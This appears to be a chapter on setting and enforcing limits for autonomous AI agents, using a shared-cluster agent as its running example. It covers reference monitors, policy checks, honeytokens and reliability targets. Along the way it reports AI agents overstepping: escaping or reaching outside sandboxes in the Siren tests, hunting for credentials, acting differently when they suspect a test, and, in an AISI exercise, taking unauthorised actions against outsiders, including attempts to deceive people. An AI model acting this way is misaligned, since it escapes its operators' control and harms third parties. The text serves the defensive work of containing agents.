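Some actions can be reversed only for a limited time. If a cluster keeps deleted files for 24 hours, a deletion is reversible only if somebody notices within a day. Reversibility also depends on quantity, since an engineer can easily rename one file back but might never sort out 10,000. A boundary should therefore limit how much a system does in total as well as what it does in a single action.

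Pan and colleagues warn that many violations are often harmless while a few are catastrophic. If 99 violations cost $10 each and one costs $100,000, preventing all 99 small ones would save less than 1% of the total cost. Counting violations is therefore a poor way to decide where the boundary needs to be strictest.

The response to a detected risk can escalate with its severity, from extra logging to a pause, a request for confirmation, a block and finally isolation of the system. People should grade actions by severity and reversibility before the agent starts, because both are hard to judge from a single command.

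### Five levels of autonomy

A boundary can also specify how closely the user takes part in the work. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. Their five levels are separate from SAE's driving levels, and each takes its name from the user's role:

| Level | User's role | What this would mean on the cluster |
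|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The engineer plans and runs the experiments, and the agent helps on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | They divide the work, and she can take over the agent's share at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and runs the experiments but regularly asks for her views |
| 4 | Approver | The agent contacts her only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants to do something consequential |
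| 5 | Observer | The agent makes every decision, and she can only read the logs or use an emergency off-switch |

Developers can choose the level separately from the agent's ability and tools. A very capable agent can consult its user before every step, while a simple one that can only use a calculator might run unsupervised. The essay recommends level 4 for work with many low-stakes decisions but warns that approvers may start approving actions without properly reviewing them. Level 5 may be justified where a user's intervention would make the result worse, or in a closed environment where mistakes cannot affect the outside world.

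Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body issue "autonomy certificates", each stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate with given tools and in a given environment. The developer would submit the agent with an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent stays at or below that level, and the body would run its own tests. A new tool or environment could invalidate the certificate, and the developer would then have to renew it, perhaps through a faster process for minor changes.

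A certificate would help an operator buying an agent from somebody else, but it could not replace the other parts of a boundary, because an agent certified for level 4 might have access to one folder or to every backup on the cluster. The level may also indicate less about risk than it seems to. Feng and colleagues point out that a level 4 agent that needs only a user's click to earn money is about as risky as a level 5 agent that earns it unaided. Requiring approval could easily make just as little difference to the risk of destructive actions, since Anthropic's testers approved 86% of dangerous commands.

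In the proposed test, testers would first let the agent work alone, then add more help from a user until the agent passed a set share of tasks. The amount of help would determine the agent's level, so an agent could get a low level because it lacks skill, even if it never stops to ask for permission. A body that wants to certify restraint would also need to test whether the agent waits when it could succeed by going ahead.

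### A boundary for the cluster agent

The following boundary would suit the overnight agent at level 4. The limits are illustrative.

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Run the experiments on tonight's approved list and summarise the results by 8 a.m. |
| Tools | The job scheduler, log reader, file tools and the project's own code. Nothing that changes accounts or permissions. |
| Data | Read the project's storage and three named shared datasets. Write only to the project's storage. Never treat text in a file or log as permission to act. |
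| Network destinations | The project's code repository and the cluster's internal software library only. |
| Spending | At most 40 jobs at once and 1,000 processor-hours a night. No purchases. |
| Duration | Midnight to 8 a.m. No job may run later without approval. |
| People affected | No other team may lose files, results or running jobs through the agent's actions. |
| Deletion | Only temporary files that the agent created. They stay in a recovery folder for 24 hours. |
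| Approval | Deleting results, exceeding a limit or sending anything outside the project must wait until the engineer is at work. |
| Never | Alter other teams' storage, any backup, the monitor or the agent's own logs. |
| Stopping or asking | Stop and leave the engineer a message if a file's owner is unclear, the monitor fails, a reviewer refuses three requests in a row or no rule covers the situation. |
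| Safe state | The agent starts nothing new, saves and pauses its jobs, and leaves at least one complete copy of every dataset. |
| Owner | The engineer responsible for the cluster, who reviews this page after any change to the model, tools or storage. |

Suppose that at three in the morning another team's faulty job starts filling the disk that all the teams share. The disk has 2,000 gigabytes free and the job writes 100 a minute, so the disk will be full in 20 minutes and every team's jobs will begin to fail.

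The quickest remedy would be to cancel the other team's job, but the boundary forbids it. This is probably right, since the agent can't be sure that the job is faulty rather than just large. The agent may delete its own 500 gigabytes of temporary files, but the rule that makes deletion reversible moves them to a recovery folder on the same disk. Deleting them therefore frees no space and doesn't gain the five minutes it otherwise should. Emptying the folder might help, but the boundary doesn't specify whether the agent may do so, and the folder could also contain other teams' deleted files.

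No rule covers the situation, so the agent should stop and save its jobs. If saving them takes 300 gigabytes, the disk has plenty of room at first. But if the agent recognises the problem only once the disk is full, it cannot save anything and the night's work is lost. Like the vehicle that hit the deer, it would then stop in a worse state than it should have reached, and no one would read its message until morning. If it had paged the engineer at once, she would have needed about 15 minutes to wake up and understand the alert, leaving her five minutes to cancel the faulty job.

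The boundary stops the agent from harming other teams, but they can still suffer a failure that a phone call could have prevented. The operators should move the recovery folder to another disk, and have the agent save its jobs and page the engineer whenever free space falls below 2,000 gigabytes. A threshold of 1,000 would be too low, because the remaining space could fill in ten minutes. This rule works whatever is filling the disk, so the operators don't have to foresee each possible cause. ISO recommends testing vehicles in scenarios inside, outside and at the edge of their domain, and the operators could test the agent the same way by deliberately filling a small test disk.

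### The cost in usefulness

A general-purpose agent is valuable partly because nobody has to foresee every step of its work. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) classes coding agents such as Claude Code as general-purpose because they can edit files, run commands and use the internet. A domain-specific agent has a fixed range of tasks and only the tools needed for them. The cluster boundary reduces an agent's generality. If an experiment crashes with an unfamiliar error, the agent can't search the web for a fix that might take a minute, and the experiment may have to wait until morning.

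Tight limits can also fail because people turn them off. Many Claude Code users turn off permission checks or write very broad allow rules, and an operator whose agent stops every night would be tempted to do the same. A somewhat looser boundary that people keep in place may protect them better.

But restricting a model in one task does not make it less general. *Agentic Problem Frames* (2026) describes turning a general-purpose model into a specialised "Job Performer" by giving it a defined context and tools. The same model could do a different job under a different boundary. Clear limits may even make an agent more useful. In Yang and colleagues' tests, automated reviewers blocked far fewer harmless actions once they knew the permitted scope. This is evidence for clear boundaries rather than tight ones, and it does not measure how much useful work a tight boundary prevents. Operators could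 estimate that by recording every refusal and later checking which actions would have been safe and helpful.

The best compromise is usually to give the agent wide freedom where mistakes would do little harm and narrow limits where nobody could undo them. An agent on a shared cluster, for example, could try anything in an isolated copy of the project, with no access to other teams' files or the internet. If the operators then found from the records that refusals were blocking harmless work, they could relax one limit at a time, perhaps starting with access to a few documentation sites. Preset limits are still a problem for open-ended research, where the most useful next step may be one that nobody thought to permit. Operators there have to accept some delays or keep someone available to extend the limits during the work.

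## Enforcing the limits

Operators can enforce a boundary by writing it into the model's instructions and relying on the model to follow it, or by having other software refuse any action that breaks it. An instruction takes almost no effort to add and can set limits that no program could check, such as "don't delete anything a colleague might still want". But it gives no protection if the model misreads it, overlooks it or follows hostile text instead.

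Such a failure can easily go unnoticed. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) examines customer-service agents whose tools carry out any correctly formatted request, while the company's policy exists only as a document for the model to read. If an agent cancels a booking against policy, the cancellation succeeds without an error, and the agent may then confidently report that it has finished the job.

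On the cluster, the rule "write only to the project's storage" could be a sentence in the agent's instructions or a setting in the storage system. The instruction makes the agent less likely to attempt a forbidden deletion, while the setting makes the attempt fail.

### The reference monitor and least privilege

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, describes the classic design for limits of the second kind. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and had to assume that some would write programs to reach data they were not cleared to see. Anderson's panel recommended a reference monitor, which checks each time a program tries to use data, a device or another program against a list of what its user may do. The list works like a table, with a row for each user or program and a column for each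 file or device. On the cluster, the agent's row would contain "read and write" under its own project's storage, "read" under three shared datasets and nothing under other teams' storage.

The mechanism has to meet three conditions:

1. It checks every access, without exception.
2. The programs it checks cannot alter it.
3. It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

A Honeywell system of the time shows how hard these requirements are to meet. Its hardware kept each program inside its own area of memory, but to read or write a file, a program had to call the operating system, which mostly ran with that check switched off. Treating the whole operating system as the monitor didn't help, because nobody could fully analyse its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions. Testers had also broken into it several times.

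A language model cannot reliably enforce its own limits, because hostile text can change its behaviour and nobody can completely analyse its billions of learned numbers. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) therefore treats the agent as an untrusted component that may attempt anything, and puts enforcement entirely outside it. Operators then don't need to know why an agent attempts something dangerous. Anthropic lists four possible reasons: the agent is too eager to help, it makes an honest mistake, hostile text has hijacked it, or it is pursuing a goal of its own. A storage system that blocks the agent from deleting another team's files gives the same protection in all four cases.

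The monitor only enforces the list it has, so the list needs to be short. Saltzer and Schroeder set out the rule for this in 1975 and called it least privilege. *Protection of Information*, a summary of their principles, says users and programs should get only the privileges "they legitimately need, and no others". If 20 teams share the cluster, an agent logged in as an administrator could delete every team's files, while an agent with its own narrow account could delete only its own team's. Somebody has to work out which privileges the agent needs, though, and update them as its work changes.

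### Six layers around the cluster agent

No single mechanism covers everything an agent can do, so operators combine several.

| Layer | What it guarantees | What it assumes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process or machine isolation | The agent's programs cannot reach files or programs outside their enclosure | The isolating software has no exploitable flaw, and its settings are correct | Extra set-up for each new tool |
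| Network restrictions | The agent can contact only listed addresses | No listed address passes data on to others | No web searches, and delays when the agent needs new software |
| Short-lived credentials | A leaked password or token soon stops working | The service that issues tokens refuses improper renewals | Work stops if that service fails |
| Policy check on each tool call | No call that breaks a written rule runs | The rules are complete, the facts are true and no call avoids the check | Writing the rules, and some useful work blocked |
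| Spending and rate limits | The agent's total use stays under a cap | The limit counts the thing that matters | Large legitimate jobs have to wait |
| Staged changes with rollback | Operators can restore the earlier state | Someone notices the fault in time, and its effects stay inside the system | Storage and delay |

**Isolation.** A container gives a program its own view of files and processes but usually shares the machine's operating system with other programs. A virtual machine runs a separate operating system, so it shares less. Help Net Security's *AI agents escape significantly less once you close the door* (2026), which the security company Escape sponsored, reports that agents escaped from misconfigured containers but did not escape from hardened ones in any test. Isolation also takes a lot of work to maintain. According to Anthropic, each new capability needs its own configuration,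 and anything that requires access to the network or the host machine breaks the isolation. The cluster agent has to start jobs on shared machines, so its isolation cannot be complete.

**Network restrictions.** An agent that cannot escape its machine can still do harm through an open internet connection. The cluster boundary allows connections only to a code repository and an internal software library. If the repository were public, the agent could still publish private results there without contacting a forbidden address.

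Short-lived credentials limit how long a leaked token can be used. Anthropic's internal incident log includes an agent that uploaded an engineer's access token to a computing cluster, and another that ran into a login error and started searching configuration files for other tokens. A token that leaks at 3 a.m. and expires at 8 a.m. remains valid for five hours, long enough for about 1,250 actions at the first agent's pace. A token that lasts ten minutes would allow about 40. A short life does not restrict an agent that can keep renewing its token, so the token should also grant few permissions.

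**Policy checks.** A policy check applies written rules to each call, whereas an approval gate relies on a reviewer's judgement. Before a shop's agent exchanges an item, for example, the check could confirm that the order belongs to this customer and that the customer agreed to this exact exchange. It should get these facts from the shop's records rather than from the agent, which could be wrong or repeat a lie it has read.

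**Spending and rate limits.** A cap of 60 deletions an hour lets an agent make all 60 in the first minute. A cap of one a minute would allow about 17 in the 17 minutes that the engineer needs to answer an alert and stop the agent. The limit must count files rather than commands, because a single command can delete a folder with thousands of files.

In *Agenra*, a policy language for agents, Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026) count each attempt against its quota before the tool runs. An email that seems to have failed still counts, because it may have gone out, so the agent cannot simply send it again. They also show that loosening a limit can break legitimate work. Suppose an agent may delete file A once and file B once, and the software checks the agent's permissions in order, starting with the one for B. An operator then widens that permission to cover either file. If the agent now deletes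 A, it uses up the wider permission and can no longer delete B. It could also use the remaining permission to delete A a second time, which was never permitted as part of the task.

**Staged changes.** An agent that has to convert 1,000 files to a new format could convert ten, check them and then do the rest, keeping the originals for a week. Checking a small batch catches common faults more reliably than rare ones. If the conversion damages 1% of files at random, a batch of ten has only about a 10% chance of including a damaged one, while a batch of 100 has a 63% chance. Damaged files can be restored from the originals if someone notices within the week, but some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

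### What a proof about permissions covers

Several research groups have tried to make the policy check satisfy Anderson's third condition. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, wrote one in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify mathematical proofs. It allows a call only when four things are true:

allow = (at least one permission applies) and (every requirement holds) and (no prohibition applies) and (no needed fact is missing or malformed)

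The requirements can refer to earlier events, such as "the agent has already looked up this order". Sankar and colleagues proved that the program allows a call only if the call satisfies a separate mathematical definition of the policy, so anyone who accepts that definition doesn't have to test the program on every possible history.

The rule-based check was tested with five fairly small language models. In a customer service simulation, 45 rules covered 43 tools. In a second test, DTap, which measured how often attackers could hijack the agent with hostile instructions, the rules gave the agent read-only access, so it could not change any records. *NOMOS* (2026) tested a similar check with rules that a language model had extracted from a written policy.

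| Test | Measure of unsafe behaviour | Without check | With check | Success at legitimate tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sankar and colleagues, customer service | Forbidden calls that ran | At least 33 | 0 | 72.7% → 70.9% |
| Sankar and colleagues, DTap | Direct attacks that succeeded | 57.9% | 5.9% | 53.1% → 12.5% |
| Sankar and colleagues, DTap, telecoms only | Direct attacks that succeeded | 55.1% | 2.4% | About 75% in both |
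| *NOMOS*, first result | Record-changing calls that broke the policy | 66.3% | 2.6% | Rose in one of the areas tested |
| *NOMOS*, second result | Record-changing calls that broke the policy | 30.8% | 6.9% | As above |

The read-only rules caused the sharp drop in success from 53.1% to 12.5%. Success stayed the same on telecoms tasks, which rarely required the agent to change anything. A policy that permitted harmless changes would block less useful work, but it would probably let more attacks through as well.

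Explaining why a call was refused also seems to help. When the check returned a bare refusal, success in customer service fell to 68.9%, a drop unlikely to be due to chance. When it also named the broken rule and gave a hint, the agents recovered from 9.1% of refusals instead of 5.5%, and the remaining drop in success was small enough to be due to chance.

The proof assumes that the rules express what the company wants, that the program reporting the facts is accurate, and that every consequential call goes through the check. Even with the check and its hints, a language model acting as judge flagged agents for breaking the company's written policy in 6.5% of customer-service conversations, compared with 9.7% without the check. Some of these flags were mistakes, but others involved requirements that nobody had turned into formal rules. The check also cannot stop harm done by words alone,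 such as bad medical advice.

Translating a written policy into rules is the weak point. *NOMOS* treats rules from a language model as untrusted and screens them for defects. When its designers removed one screening step, 2.1% to 14.3% of attacks succeeded, depending on the area. *ActGov* (2026) likewise lets a model propose rules but not approve them. It checks for gaps and conflicts with a solver, a program that searches for logical contradictions, and uses records of harmless tasks to find rules that are too strict. But the monitor still "cannot enforce the missing rule", as Shivakumar and colleagues put it.

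Changes to the rules need checking too. Shivakumar and colleagues wrote 51 policy revisions, of which 21 still allowed all the legitimate work and 30 blocked some of it. Their software certified all 21 and none of the 30. But this result doesn't show that the certified revisions were safe. In their example of an agent that may send a report once, raising the quota to two blocked no legitimate work but allowed a second, unwanted email.

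Checks on single calls also miss harmful combinations, as in Hossain and colleagues' example of raw invoice data inside a permitted attachment. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* addresses this by recording which messages, files and tool results influenced each action. A rule can then block any email whose contents came from a private source. Agenra tracks the origin of data similarly, but relies on the application to label each source correctly.

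### Fixed rules and learned classifiers

A fixed rule gives the same answer every time, runs in microseconds and lets people verify its decisions in advance, but it cannot account for what a user meant. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old versions of some code), and the agent began deleting the copies on a shared server. A fixed rule must either forbid all such deletions or allow some that this user never wanted. A learned classifier, such as the automated reviewer in Claude Code, can assess whether the request covers the action, but it makes mistakes that nobody can rule out in advance.

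Fixed rules are harder to write for an agent that can use a command line. Sankar and colleagues' check blocks all general shell commands because it cannot determine their effects. That rule would make the cluster agent useless, so the storage system and the network should enforce its fixed rules instead.

Suppose 80% of the agent's seriously harmful actions would involve other teams' storage, where a fixed rule blocks them all. A classifier reviews the rest and misses 17%, the rate Anthropic found for real cases of overstepping. If the agent attempts 0.2 seriously harmful actions a night, then 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.17 = 0.0068 would get through each night, or about one every 147 nights. With the classifier alone, one would get through about every 29 nights. The 80% is an assumption, but a fixed rule helps most when it covers the most common serious errors.

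User-written rules can also interfere with the classifier. If a rule allows any script to run, the classifier never checks the commands most able to do damage. Claude Code therefore drops such rules when the classifier is on, although Anthropic admits that its list of rules to drop is bound to be incomplete.

### How often models overstep

Enforcement would matter less if models rarely tried to go beyond their limits. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes Siren, the evaluation Anthropic uses to measure how often they try. It gives a model a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox and puts something useful outside, such as a file or a password. Nobody tells the model to leave the sandbox. The test has 26 sandboxes and more than 1,700 scenarios. Hardened outer isolation keeps the model away from real systems.

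The results depend on what counts as overstepping. Recent Claude models reached outside the sandbox, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios, according to *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (Yang Liang, 2026), a Chinese news report on the evaluation. They used what they found there much less often. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. On the strictest measure, which counts only use without a reasonable justification, the rate was 25.8% for Mythos 5 and between 0.6% and 1.6% for Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models.

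This is a large improvement within one family of models, and Anthropic has not fully established its cause. Mythos 5.2's outputs also mentioned a suspected test more often than those of other recent Claude models, so it may behave differently in real work.

Plain instructions were surprisingly effective. Attempts to reach outside the sandbox fell by 68% to 96% when the system prompt described the sandbox and its limits and instructed the model to stop and report if it lacked access. Adding an automated reviewer and a tool for reporting weaknesses reduced unjustified use to zero in five models and to 0.1% in Mythos 5. Operators should write such instructions, but they work by changing what the model tries to do, and Anthropic warns that they cannot replace a correctly configured sandbox.

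The *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a cybersecurity exercise that AISI ran 122 times with seven models in July 2026. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations on the internet, including attempts to deceive people and to get harmful code into public software. These attempts failed, and AISI found no resulting harm.

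Nine of the ten runs were among the 43 by Mythos 5, a rate of 21%, and the other was among 35 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The 21% figure is a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would do this elsewhere. One agent took most of the actions in a sustained effort, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind, so the runs were not independent. AISI had also left internet access open, switched off the developers' filters against misuse, and not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules. But agents also overstepped in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

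Rates in ordinary use appear far lower. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 reports one class of unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, whereas the same model misused outside resources in 12.7% of Siren scenarios. Monitoring misses some cases, and the two figures count different things, but most of the gap is probably because Siren always provides a way out and a reason to take it. If only one ordinary session in 1,000 provided both, then at Siren's rates Mythos 5 would use outside credentials or files in about one session in 2,600, and Mythos 5.2 in about one in 32,000. Developers can lower these rates by training better models, and operators by leaving fewer openings.

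### Shared services and configuration errors

Many gaps in a program's isolation come from services it shares with other programs. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended keeping shared mechanisms to a minimum. The Honeywell operating system, for example, acted on behalf of every user and had more power than any of them. A cluster's job scheduler can create the same weakness if it runs every job under one powerful account, because even an agent in a tightly sealed container can then submit a job that does what the agent itself may not. The scheduler should run each job with the rights of whoever submitted it. If a service cannot distinguish between users in this way, the operators could give the agent its own copy, though this would require more machines and maintenance.

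Configuration errors can remove a layer of protection without anybody noticing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during tests built by an evaluation partner. The model's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the model to the internet. The instructions may have made matters worse, because a model that believes it is in a simulation has less reason to hold back.

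One of these incidents happened in January, but Anthropic did not discover it until August. The company's first search covered about 141,000 test records and missed a set of tests that also had internet access. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million records and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of access. This wider search found no further cases as serious as the first four. Simply trying to reach an outside address before each test could have revealed the connection on the first day.

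In AISI's incident, the agents never tried to break out of their virtual machines, unlike the OpenAI models that got past their isolation controls in July 2026. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access. It had accepted that risk with earlier models and did not reconsider it quickly enough as newer ones became more capable. A setting can therefore become wrong even if nobody changes it. AISI now requires a specific justification for internet access in each evaluation.

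### Testing the boundary continuously

The cluster's operators could test the boundary every night with an ordinary script that runs under the agent's account. It would try to write to a dummy folder in another team's storage, contact a harmless outside address and use an expired token. If any attempt succeeded, the agent would not start. If the operators ran the test only every 90 nights, an error that appeared at a random time would go unnoticed for 45 nights on average. If the agent attempted one seriously harmful action every five nights, it would attempt about nine in that time, and any that only the faulty layer would have blocked could succeed.

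Such a script tests only the openings somebody has thought of, but decoys can reveal others. Anthropic's *Containing AI agents with honeytokens* (2026) explains how operators can put fake passwords or other unique strings in places that an agent shouldn't access. If one of these strings appears in text being sent to the model, the system blocks the request and the agent cannot continue normally. *Anthropic tests digital tripwires for AI agents escaping their sandboxes* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that this would have interrupted 1,209 of 1,294 recorded escapes, or 93%. Anthropic calculated the figure by replaying old sessions, so it doesn't show what agents would do after a block.

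On the cluster, decoys could also reduce false alarms. The general monitor in the earlier example raised about 20 a night, but the agent has almost no innocent reason to read a fake password in another team's folder. The main exception would be a legitimate search that passed through the folder. However, decoys work only after the agent has crossed the boundary, and only if it reads one. A person who learned a decoy string could also send it in prompts to block the organisation's own requests until staff replaced it.

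A new model can also find openings that an older one missed, so operators should repeat their tests whenever the model changes. Anthropic now runs Siren on new Claude models before deployment. But Anderson noted that when expert testers fail to break into a system, the only safe conclusion is that its security is unknown. The cluster's operators can at least add every opening they discover to the nightly script, so that the same mistake cannot return unnoticed.

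## Setting a reliability target

Even well-enforced limits let some harmful actions through, so somebody has to decide how many are acceptable. A reliability target states this as a number, which determines how much protection a system's operators have to build. A phrase like "almost never" is too vague to serve as a target. If the cluster agent destroyed one team's results in three years, its operators could reasonably disagree about whether it had met that standard.

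### What the number counts

Like any reliability claim, a target needs the failure definition, operating conditions and evidence that Pan and colleagues call for. It also needs a unit for exposure, the amount of use over which failures are counted. Three lost folders, for example, would be a fairly good record over 10,000 nights but a terrible one over ten. Operators rarely record exposure, and without it nobody can convert their incident counts into rates.

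Suppose the cluster's operators would tolerate one serious event in ten years. The full target might look like this:

| Part | Cluster target |
|---|---|
| Failure | The agent does serious damage that nobody can undo within a day, such as destroying another team's results or a week-long job |
| Operating conditions | The current model, instructions and tools, with about 2,000 actions a night inside the written boundary |
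| Exposure | Nights of operation |
| Limit | One failure in 3,650 nights, on average |

The failure definition covers only damage that nobody can undo, so a good backup helps the operators meet the target. If the definition were "the agent deletes another team's files", a backup would make no difference. Pan and colleagues also count it as a success when a system recognises that its reasoning is incomplete and stops or asks for help. Under that rule, an agent could meet the target by stopping every night, so the operators would need a separate target for finished work.

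The unit of exposure can change the target just as much. If 20 teams share the cluster and each would accept one serious loss in ten years, the cluster as a whole could have two a year. A target of one serious loss in ten years for the whole cluster would be 20 times stricter.

A safety target also needs to be separate from average performance. Rabanser and colleagues calculate an agent's safety score by multiplying the probability of a violation by the average severity of violations, then subtracting the result from 1. Severity runs from 0.25 for low to 1 for high. An agent that commits a high-severity violation in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as one that commits a low-severity violation in 4% of tasks, though most operators would much prefer the second agent. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide rare, severe failures.

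### Where one in a billion comes from

Aviation's best-known target, one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, began as a rough estimate. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, traces it to Concorde. In the 1960s, British officials put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed roughly a tenth of them to faults in aircraft systems. All such faults together should therefore cause less than one severe accident per ten million hours. Checking every hazard against a combined limit was impractical, so the officials assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 ways for its systems to fail catastrophically, and gave each an equal share:

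(1 ÷ 1,000,000) × (1 ÷ 10) × (1 ÷ 100) = 1 ÷ 1,000,000,000 per flight hour

The target applies to each catastrophic failure condition, not to the whole aircraft. An aircraft with 100 such conditions could meet it and still suffer a catastrophic failure every ten million hours.

Less severe failures may happen more often:

| Severity | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, some discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 |
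| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

The figures are approximate. For catastrophic failures, the FAA may accept a calculated rate up to three times the limit, because component failure data are rarely precise.

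Meeting the numerical target is not enough. With narrow exceptions, no single failure may lead to a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. If experience shows that a failure calculated to be one in a billion can happen, the calculation doesn't make the design acceptable. The FAA also considers it infeasible to quantify flight crews' errors, which should make the cluster's operators cautious about treating an engineer's alertness as a fixed percentage.

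### Safety integrity levels

Industrial plants often use another system, from the International Electrotechnical Commission. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), better known as IEC 61508, covers equipment that performs safety functions, such as closing a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. It defines four safety integrity levels, each with a range of target failure rates. The certifier Intertek (2026) reproduces the ranges from the 2010 edition:

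| Level | Rarely used: probability of failure on demand | Frequently or continuously used: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

A demand is an occasion when a safeguard has to work. An emergency valve might go years without one, so engineers judge it by how likely it is to close when needed. A safeguard in constant use has no separate demands, so they count its dangerous failures per hour instead.

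The required figure follows from the harm that people will tolerate. In Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?*, a page from a maker of safety equipment, it depends on the demand rate and the tolerable rate of harm:

probability of failure on demand = tolerable rate of harm ÷ rate of demands

The cluster agent attempts 0.2 seriously harmful actions a night, and the operators tolerate one serious event in 3,650 nights. The safeguards together must therefore fail on no more than (1 ÷ 3,650) ÷ 0.2 = 1 in 730 of those actions, a 730-fold reduction in risk.

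One failure in 730 demands falls within level 2 for rarely used safeguards. But a demand every five nights is frequent, so the hourly column fits better. One event over 3,650 eight-hour nights is about 3.4 × 10⁻⁵ an hour, which is too high even for level 1. Because the same target gives different results depending on the type of use, a supplier's claim of "level 2" is incomplete without it.

IEC also limits how much reliability anyone may claim for a single safety-related system. The lowest permitted figures are one failure in 100,000 demands or one per billion hours, which the standard treats as the limit of what relatively complex systems can achieve. Such figures are easier to apply to wear than to design mistakes. Engineers can estimate how often a relay wears out from records of similar relays. A design mistake, however, causes a systematic failure, which recurs whenever the conditions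 that trigger it recur, and the standard accepts that its probability "cannot in general be quantified". The standard instead sets requirements for avoiding and controlling such faults, and lets a developer who has met all of them treat the target as achieved.

A language model's errors come from its training and instructions, so they are more like design mistakes than failures from worn hardware. Testers can measure the error rate on a sample of tasks, but that rate may not hold for tasks that differ from the sample. Language models also lack an established set of development methods that would justify treating a reliability target as met.

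### As low as reasonably practicable

In Britain, an organisation that has reached a tolerable level of risk may still have to reduce it further, because risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). *ALARP "at a glance"*, from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), takes its definition from Edwards v. National Coal Board, a 1949 court case in which a mine owner had to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. Under HSE's advice on cost-benefit analysis, an organisation must therefore adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

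HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for sites where major accidents could happen, divides risks into three regions. An organisation must reduce an intolerable risk almost regardless of cost. For a broadly acceptable risk, it can rely on current codes and good practice. For a risk between these two regions, it has to show, in as much detail as the risk warrants, that further reduction would not be reasonably practicable.

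On the cluster, one serious event in ten years could mark the upper edge of the middle region. Suppose each event costs $200,000 in lost work, so the expected loss at the target is $20,000 a year. A second backup system would halve that loss, saving $10,000 a year, but would cost $15,000 a year to run. It would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. Under ALARP the operators should probably still buy it, because a cost one and a half times the benefit is not grossly disproportionate. They could reasonably refuse if it cost $1 million a year.

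The principle is a useful guard against treating a target as permission to stop improving. However, applying it to AI requires estimates of cost and benefit, which usually come from the company that would have to pay for the measure. That company has an obvious reason to overestimate the cost and underestimate the benefit.

### Dividing up the 730-fold reduction

No single safeguard on the cluster is likely to reduce risk 730-fold, so the operators have to divide the reduction among several. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers measured two of them together by having a person and the automated reviewer judge the same dangerous commands. In 110 of the 1,053 cases (10.4%), both missed the danger. Requiring both to approve every command would therefore reduce the risk about 9.6-fold, and boundaries and recovery would have to reduce it by a further factor of about 76.

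The earlier example assumed that 80% of the agent's seriously harmful actions involve other teams' storage, where a fixed rule blocks them. That rule contributes a factor of five. Recovery then has to undo the damage from about 14 in every 15 of the remaining harmful actions:

| Safeguard | Share of harmful actions that get past it | Serious events that remain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | One every 5 nights |
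| Person and automated reviewer | 10.4% | One every 48 nights |
| Fixed rule on storage | 20% | One every 239 nights |
| Recovery | 6.6% | One every 3,650 nights |

Recovery could meet its share if most of the remaining damage affected saved jobs and shared datasets with good backups. But backups can't reverse the publication of private data, so if that caused much of the damage, the operators would have to block outside connections more strictly.

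The engineer contributes little. If the engineer slept through the night and the automated reviewer worked alone, the factor left for boundaries and recovery would rise only from 76 to 80. The reviewer's own miss rate matters much more. The reviewer alone would leave a factor of 124 at the 17% miss rate Anthropic measured on real cases of overstepping, and 591 at the 81% Ji and colleagues found for ambiguous requests. Clearly stating what the agent is permitted to do would therefore help meet the target more than adding a human reviewer.

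### When safeguards fail together

The allocation multiplies the shares that get past each safeguard. This is correct only if one safeguard is no more likely to fail when another has failed. A common-cause failure, in which several safeguards fail together for the same reason, violates that assumption.

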